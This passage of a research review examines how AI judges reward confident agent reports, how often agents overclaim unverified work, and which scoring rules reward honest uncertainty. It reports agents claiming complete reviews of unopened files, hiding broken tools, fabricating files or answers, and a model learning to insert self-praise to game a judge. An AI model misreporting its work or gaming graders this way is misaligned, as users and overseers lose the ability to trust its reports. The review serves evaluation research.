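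The penalty varied by judge. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the same answers when they were hedged, and Llama 3 70B accepted only 3 points fewer. The judges didn't reward added confidence either. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of correct answers that included phrases such as "I am confident that", slightly below its rate for plain answers. On this evidence, an agent would score best by stating its result without hedges or claims of confidence.

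If a judge treated reports on the payment export as GPT-4o treated these answers, it would pass 92.7% of working fixes and 17.9% of broken ones when the agent wrote "Fixed", but only 73.7% and 11.4% when the agent added a caveat. If the fix had a 0.75 chance of working, the expected score would be 0.74 for "Fixed" and 0.58 for the caveated report. Hidden tests would give both an expected score of 0.75. The 16-point difference between the reports is only an illustration, since a judge of agents sees much more than one sentence, and these judges date from 2024.

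The judge's instructions can also change how much assertiveness affects the result. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive. This moved the probability of the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, but by at most 2 points with the most resistant of three prompting methods.

Some hedged answers deserve a penalty. In *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, one system often noted that the evidence was missing and then supplied a nearby figure, such as another year's value. That figure could mislead a reader as easily as a confident mistake could. A judge should lower the score for the wrong figure, which is different from penalizing a correct answer for its caveat.

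The closest evidence for agents concerns doubts expressed by someone other than the agent. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect the files, databases and code that an agent had left behind. They then added a false note to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert disagreed with the verdict the judge had reached without the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 11% of its correct verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 38%. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the new database but still failed the run in deference to the expert.

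Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the run led judges to reverse about 11% of their correct verdicts, averaged over the judges and datasets. On four of the five datasets, false notes led judges to fail good work more often than to pass bad work. An agent's own "this might not work" could have a similar effect, but that is a guess, because the notes came from an outside reviewer and had roughly half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed them among the agent's own messages.

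### Giving the judge something better to go on

Designers can reduce over-crediting by making the judge rely less on the agent's account. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge that matches screenshots to each requirement of the task and gives them priority over the agent's claims. It passed 1 to 8% of failed runs. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge, which sees screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its full list of actions, passed at least 45%.

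Whether the judge reads the final answer can't explain all of that difference. WebJudge doesn't read it and still passed at least 22% of failed runs, and the new judge also used a newer model. Rosset and colleagues credit the whole design, including carefully separated criteria and a check for unrequested side effects.

A judge can also inspect the environment. In *VeriCUA* (2026), ordinary judges passed 15 to 28% of failed runs on three computer-use benchmarks, while a verifier that explored the application before deciding passed 5 to 14%. The verifier reached a verdict on only 70 to 82% of runs and counted the rest as failures.

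*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studied false answers that agents gave after a tool had described its own output misleadingly. Giving judges the missing facts reduced the number of false answers they accepted, but asking them whether the answer was correct didn't help by itself. The judges rejected all 46 answers in the test only when they were given the facts and asked that question.

Better grading criteria may help a little when nobody can inspect the environment. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used a program to repeatedly revise a judge's rubric against runs with known outcomes. On new tau-bench runs, the rate of false passes fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as "roughly half", and the difference is three runs. Overall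 agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly. The method is promising, but the result is too small to show that it works.

### When judge scores rank or train agents

A judge that accepts false claims of success can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and admits all 40 failures, while a second completes 50 and falsely claims success on the rest. If the judge passes all the completed work, fails every admitted failure and accepts half of the false claims, the first agent scores 60 and the second scores 75. The second agent scores higher whenever the judge accepts more than one in five of its false claims.

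If developers use the same scores for reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely, every failed run gives the model an incentive to claim success, because that sometimes earns a point and admitting failure earns nothing. Random errors by the judge would add noise, but this error consistently favors claims of success.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how optimization finds such errors. In one system, a program rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 happened to be near the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder as an improvement.

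In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to simulate the environments in which agents work. Given an agent's command, the model predicts what the terminal, website or app would return. During RL, most of the reward came from an LLM judge that rated these predictions for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to insert assurances of success, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without its predictions becoming more accurate.

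The simulator was predicting an environment's output rather than reporting on its own work, and the team doesn't say how often it gave unfounded assurances. But the case shows that training against a judge can produce such assurances without anyone asking for them. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in SALMON, an earlier project whose assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect.

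The Qwen team responded with three changes. Part of the reward came from automatic correctness checks, which praise couldn't affect. The judge had to compare predictable output exactly with the real output, so self-praise there didn't raise the reward. The software also removed the simulator's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. An agent's final report is harder to protect this way because the user needs the agent's own account of what it did. The judge therefore has to check the account's claims against the transcript rather than discard it.

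## How often agents report unverified work as done

Published rates of overclaiming run from about 2% to 80%, mainly because the studies count different things and divide by different totals.

### Reviews of unopened files

OverclaimBench, a test suite by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan for a software team (519). Each collection fits in the context window of all eight proprietary models tested, and the researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files.

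The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent disclosed this in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. The last two groups are the misleading reports, which make up 80.4% of the runs with unopened files and 54.6% of all runs.

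| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
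| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last three columns are shares of incomplete runs. About three-quarters of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading, though it would look by far the most honest of these models if only explicit false claims were counted.

Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and a reader would probably assume that it had read them all. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a few overlooked files can't explain the results.

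An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the reports by comparing each one with a program-generated list of the files the agent had opened. This is easier than judging whether the work succeeded. The researchers collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. The verdicts are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong because the judge may repeat the same mistake.

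Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 2% of the others, so most misses came from incomplete reading rather than from the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed more defects (76.8%), but their users knew that some files remained unread.

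These rates aren't typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered collections partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models, although Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading share of the twelve.

In a separate experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the same tasks under instructions either to use subagents or to work alone, with 600 runs in each condition. Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Their effect on honesty depends on the denominator:

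| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

A user who delegates a review this way is less likely to receive a misleading report. But if the review is incomplete, the user is also less likely to be told, because admissions fell from 66 to 12. One possible reason is that a lead agent may not know that a subagent skipped some files. The researchers pooled what all the agents in a run had read, so a lead agent could repeat a subagent's false summary without seeing anything that contradicted it.

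### Reports from real programming sessions

Records of ordinary use give a better idea of everyday rates. Three studies drew on *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Because the studies share a source, they don't independently confirm one another.

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 of these sessions, took one report from each where possible, and compared its claims with the earlier conversation and tool records. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Of these, 62 had one such claim and 57 had three or more. The 435 reports include some with claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records, so the true share could be higher. Yang and colleagues warn against treating 37% as the rate for the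 whole collection, let alone for private company code.

The researchers analyzed a different set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim, and the agent had then admitted it was false or corrected it. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a different repository from the one the user's request concerned |
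| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when its own listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that a fix was already in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

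The largest category includes three common errors. In 110 claims, the agent said work was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behavior that the code didn't deliver under some conditions. In 56, it treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that the software worked. "Fixed" in the payment example is an error of this third kind.

The percentages cover only errors that users noticed, so they probably overstate the share of errors that are easy to notice. A developer soon finds out that a button doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent blamed the wrong component.

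Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times leave out the gaps before the user's next message, so they don't measure the developer's own work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely with broken software rather than the false report. The study also can't measure the harm from false claims that nobody notices, which may be greater.

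In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for points where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, rather than checking the agents' reports directly. An LLM extracted 16,118 such episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. One user asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The user then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column.

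The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions, though a session can contain more than one. It excludes false reports that nobody challenged.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This share could have grown without agents misreporting more often, because the total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. For example, if coding errors drop from 60 to 30 per thousand messages while false reports stay at 20, the share of false reports rises from 25% to 40%. The trend was not statistically significant among editor-based agents or command-line agents taken separately.

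### How 2% and 37% can both be right

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower figure from much the same data. An LLM judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from staff at Transluce, the organization where Zhang works, which researches AI behavior.

The word "severe" explains most of the difference. The judge's instructions, published with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, define overselling almost as broadly as Yang and colleagues define an unfaithful claim. The judge then had to decide separately whether a case was severe, meaning that it was flagrant (for example, the agent invented test results) or had serious consequences (for example, untested code went live).

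Two examples in those instructions show the difference between severe and less serious overselling. In the severe case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions about a product through a broken tool that returned only empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. In the other case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. This was less serious because the agent had good reason to expect the link to be there and the user could quickly check.

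Counting sessions instead of reports can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues took only one report per session, and a session often has several, so the share of sessions with at least one unfaithful report should be 37% or more. Zhang found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions. If the two samples are comparable, at most about one in twenty sessions with an unfaithful report also contains severe overselling. Zhang's team also designed their method to avoid false alarms, which widens the gap. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

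| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Report hides or denies that files went unopened | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Report has at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objects and the agent had misreported its work | 16,118 episodes | 22.6% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling, public sessions | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
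| Zhang | Severe overselling, Transluce's sessions | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

Advani's 36% rate of false success on tau2-bench has yet another denominator, since it is a share of failed runs only.

The 37% is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to trust every sentence of a report without checking. The 1.8% is a better guide to how often an agent misleads someone badly. The same judge found a rate many times lower in Transluce's own sessions, so even that figure depends heavily on the setting. The users, models and tasks all differed, and the study can't separate their effects.

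### Tasks that can't be done

The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their reviews, but in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that couldn't finish their work, like the one whose staging server was down. They wrote 200 tasks of five types, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file, and gave them to eleven models. An LLM judge then checked whether each final response disclosed the problem.

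| Obstacle | Average share hiding the problem | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

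In the third row, the percentages count only agents that used the nearby file without telling the user. When the file to download didn't exist, agents created a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of tasks. The judge was lenient and counted an agent as honest if the response or the file gave any hint that the content was invented.

GPT-5 had the 0% rate. It often wrote a substitute file too, but it always labeled the content as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's efforts to reduce deception in that model. But in similar tasks GPT-5 still hid the problem, 62.5% of the time when the reading tool was broken and 72.5% of the time when there was no download tool.

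Part of the problem was that many tasks told the agent to reply in a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options, which left little room to say that it couldn't open the file. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, the rate at which they hid the failure fell from between 87.5% and 95% to between 47.5% and 72.5%. A benchmark that accepts only an answer field also leaves agents little room to report such failures.

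Telling the same three models not to guess, and to report anything unusual, lowered the rates at which they hid the problem by 33 to 48 percentage points. Guo and colleagues call the reductions limited, which is fair in that the models still did so in between a quarter and a half of responses. But the effect is large for a sentence or two of instructions, and it shows that the models could often report the obstacle when asked.

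Every task had an obstacle, so these figures measure what agents do when they are stuck, not how often they get stuck. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Agents that estimate their own success

An agent's estimate that its work is "about 75% likely to work" helps the user only if the number is roughly right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

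GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, and 35% of the patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also barely separated working patches from failing ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). If the agent in the payment example were as overconfident as GPT-5.2 Codex, a fix it rated at 75% would have roughly a one-in-three chance of working.

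Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches were below 30%. Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain this, because the models were also overconfident about other models' patches.

The agents' estimates depended on when and how the researchers asked for them. During a run, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the third, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop barely helped users predict the outcome. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate worked better, cutting Claude's average calibration error from 37 to 24 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the same instruction lowered the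 estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, so it barely helped distinguish them.

The reviewing agents in the study above hadn't done the work themselves and couldn't run tests. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict the scores of their own submissions on astronomy and genomics tasks, and they too overestimated their results on average. Telling them to verify their answers made little difference. The share of runs with checks against reference data rose from 19% with no such instruction to 22% with the strictest one, and in about three-quarters of runs the agent checked only the format of its answer.

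When Wiedmann and colleagues gave the agents a tool that scored a draft against the correct solution, checks against reference data roughly tripled and the error in the agents' predicted scores fell sharply. The drop in error is less impressive than it sounds because the tool told the agents their scores. Still, it suggests that agents will often report an accurate number when they have one, and that some overconfidence comes from lacking a good way to check. Real tasks rarely come with a correct solution to compare against, but a working staging server would have given the payment agent a similar way to check its work.

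Models can also be overconfident before they start a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The models had no unfinished work to hide at that point, so at least some overconfidence is poor estimation.

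### Does scoring explain these rates?

In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This pattern fits the explanation that benchmarks and training have taught agents to hide unfinished work, since agents that were merely careless should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. But the pattern may also arise because an admission of failure usually makes fewer claims than a report of success, which leaves less for the records to contradict.

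Poor estimation can't be the whole explanation either. It could lead an agent to write "the fix works" in good faith, but it doesn't explain why an agent that had opened one proof would write that it had read 240. The agent doesn't need to estimate that number, because its transcript lists the files it opened.

Other causes could produce the same behavior without any reward for false reports. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat messages like "file not found" as minor glitches because they have no indication of how serious the problem is. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. The software returned an error for a misspelled field but not for a bad business decision, so the agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Models may also have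 learned the confident tone of completion messages from human writing, before any grader scored them.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations that do involve training. In the first, agents learn to write convincing summaries because graders reward them. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that agents always do what they report. Doing the work and claiming to have done it then always occur together in training, and they diverge only on longer, more tedious tasks. This could happen even if graders never rewarded a false report. A grader that checks reports against transcripts would address the first problem, but in the second it would find no false reports to correct until training included tasks that tempt agents to stop early.

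Grok-4.6 usually left gaps out of its reports and Claude Opus 5 never did, which suggests that how companies build their agents affects how the agents report. But this difference doesn't show that scoring is the cause, because the companies use different data, training methods and instructions, and most of the models ran in their makers' own software. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards for working code and completed tasks may explain the growing share of false reports, but they had no information about how the companies trained the agents in their logs. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers would have to train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how they treat the report, and then compare the copies on the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

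## Scoring rules that reward stated uncertainty

Benchmark designers can change how they score agents, however much of this behavior comes from scoring. They can deduct points for wrong results, as some school exams do, so that a wild guess no longer raises the agent's expected score. They can also ask the agent for the probability that its work will succeed, and grade that estimate.

### Penalties for wrong results

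Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong result loses L points. An agent that believes its result is correct with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points for submitting it. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the agent should submit when p is above that threshold and abstain when p is below it. Kalai and colleagues call the threshold t. They credit C. K. Chow with using penalties to control abstention. In 1970, Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input.

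In the payment example, the agent's fix has a 0.75 chance of working. Its best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for submitting the fix | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | Submit |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | Submit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | Tie |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5 | Abstain |

The first row is ordinary pass-or-fail scoring.

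Other scoring rules create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, because they find a reward easier to understand than a penalty. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only if it believes its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − t, where p is the probability of being right. For a given threshold, all three rules rank models in the same order.

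For agents, a penalty solves only part of the problem. If hidden tests grade the export with L = 9, "Fixed and tested" and "Changed but untested" still get the same score, 1 if the code works and −9 if it fails. The penalty gives the agent a reason to withhold doubtful work, but users would often prefer to receive that work with a warning, which the score doesn't reward. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining) deliberately simple, and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well.

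### Telling the model what a mistake costs

If a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has no basis for deciding whether to guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in each question how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They call a rubric closed if the question doesn't include it. With a penalty of L = 1, the question might specify that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With L = 0, the instruction would be to make a best guess.

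They compared the two on SimpleQA, using the safeguard that had lowered four models' accuracy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives the average score without this safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
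| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raised every model's score in all columns except the first, which is ordinary accuracy. A developer choosing by any of the other three columns would have kept the check.

The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse the incentive, even if the model doesn't know about it. The open rubric's effect appears in the third column, where the check no longer lowers accuracy. But the check worked differently there, because the instructions told the models never to abstain. The researchers instead had each model choose the better of its two answers. That is a fair use of an open rubric, since a system that knows the rules can adapt to them. Still, the gain of one or two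 points comes from having a second answer to choose from, so it doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

Stating the penalty also helped models that didn't use the check. With L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below 0 without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have done.

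### Do models respond to the penalty?

In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Other researchers found much weaker responses. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on three sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

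Wang and colleagues then had a simple program, rather than the models, decide which answers to submit. It withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer. But all ten scores stayed below 0, the score for never answering, because the models were so overconfident that too many wrong answers still met the threshold.

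A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is responding to the penalty for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention because it made wrong answers more heavily penalized, but the rate barely changed, falling by 0.8 percentage points.

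Lack of self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. When Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, their choice between giving it and abstaining still barely depended on the threshold. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading agents. However, eight other open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, also changed their abstention rates by less than 5 points. Either way, a benchmark with open rubrics should report how abstention changes with the penalty, because a single abstention rate doesn't show whether a model is using judgment or reacting to the wording.

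Moon also tried an external threshold, using the probability that each model gave to its answer being true. Moon corrected these probabilities against questions with known answers, and a program then let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This decline fits the penalty, but the correction did't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less popular subjects, the score at 0.75 was lower than the score for never answering.

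### Users seldom state a penalty

Kalai and colleagues note, as an objection to their own proposal, that people rarely tell a model how sure it must be. The user with the broken export, for example, didn't say whether a bad fix would be as harmful as a good one is useful, or nine times as harmful. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated penalty, but most users need an agent that can work out a sensible penalty when none is stated.

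The right penalty for a wrong answer varies greatly with the harm it could cause. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, where an overestimate could be dangerous. They suggest that a closed rubric with a suitable hidden penalty for each question could test whether models judge severity well, though someone would have to quantify the harms. *UtilityBench* (2026) addresses this problem by evaluating decisions to answer or refuse when the consequences of errors differ between inputs.

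A stated probability avoids part of the difficulty because the user can apply the threshold. If the agent hands over the export fix and says it has a 75% chance of working, a user who can easily undo a mistake may deploy it, while one who can't may wait for the integration test. For this to work, the agent needs a reason to give its real estimate.

### Grading a stated probability

A scoring rule for probabilities computes a score from the agent's stated probability and the outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if the agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

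The best-known example is the Brier score. If the agent states a probability r, its loss is (1 − r)² when the work succeeds and r² when it fails. An agent whose true belief is p has an expected loss of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the agent is, so the report can't change it. The second term is the loss added by misreporting, and it is 0 only when r = p. For the payment export, stating 0.75 gives an expected loss of 0.1875, while claiming certainty gives 0.25.

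The logarithmic score uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. These are the expected losses for an agent that believes its fix has a 75% chance of working:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
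| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.2275 | 0.787 |
| 1.00 | 0.2500 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, this agent loses the same number of points for claiming certainty as for giving its fix a 50% chance of being correct. Excessive caution also loses points, so the agent can't protect its score by reporting low confidence in everything.

A scoring rule can look fair without being proper. Suppose the grader awards the probability that the agent gave to the true outcome, which is r if the fix works and 1 − r if it fails. If the agent believes the fix has a 0.75 chance of working, its expected score is 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r. This is highest at r = 1, so the agent maximizes its expected score by claiming certainty.

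*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) proposes a score with a similar property. It is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to every possible answer, including "I don't know". In its basic form, the score is the probability on the correct answer minus the total on wrong answers, multiplied by 1 minus the probability on "I don't know". Suppose two models each put 40% on the correct answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. The two models are equal on accuracy and on the probability of the correct answer, although the first is more likely to mislead a user.

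But a model that is 75% sure of one answer gets its best expected score on this measure by putting all its probability on that answer. That score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and moving any probability to another answer or to "I don't know" lowers it. Burns acknowledges that the aim is trustworthy behavior rather than calibrated probabilities. The measure can identify models that spread probability over wrong answers when they are unsure, but it gives an agent no incentive to write "about 75%".

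Proper scores are closely related to error penalties because, as Moon notes, they amount to mixtures of the scores for different thresholds. For example, a grader could pick a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and accept the work if the agent's stated probability, r, is higher. Accepted work earns 1 − t if it succeeds and loses t if it fails. If the true probability of success is p, the agent's expected score is pr − r²/2. This is highest at r = p and matches half the Brier score apart from a term that the report can't affect. An agent with a 0.75 chance of success that claims certainty has its work accepted even at thresholds above 0.75, where it can expect to lose points. An honest probability is therefore useful to users with very different tolerances for error, and none of them has to state a penalty in advance.

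### Why calibration error is a poor target

Some benchmarks collect confidence estimates but report only how well calibrated they are. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups results by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps.

Calibration error doesn't measure how informative the stated probabilities are. In the earlier example, the agent that wrote "75%" on all its fixes and the one that sorted them into "95%" and "45%" both have a calibration error of 0. Their Brier losses are 0.1875 and 0.1275. The second agent's loss is lower because its probabilities separate the fixes more likely to be correct from those the user should check.

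Calibration error can even be lower for the less informative agent. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event has its own true probability between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities states a different number nearly every time, so nearly every group of identical forecasts contains a single event. The success rate in such a group is either 0% or 100%, which differs from the forecast by at least one third. A forecaster who writes "50%" every time has one large group and an error close to 0. Sorting the forecasts into wider bins reduces this effect but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. For all the established measures that Hartline and colleagues consider, replacing each of a forecaster's numbers with their average never increases the error.

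A forecaster who sees results along the way can also offset earlier calibration errors by misreporting later forecasts. Suppose an agent has given 100 fixes a 50% chance of working, and 55 have worked. If it now writes "50%" on ten fixes that it knows will fail, the group's success rate becomes 55 out of 110, and its measured calibration error disappears. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no calibration measure can fully remove such incentives in this setting while still separating calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. Some measures can come close.

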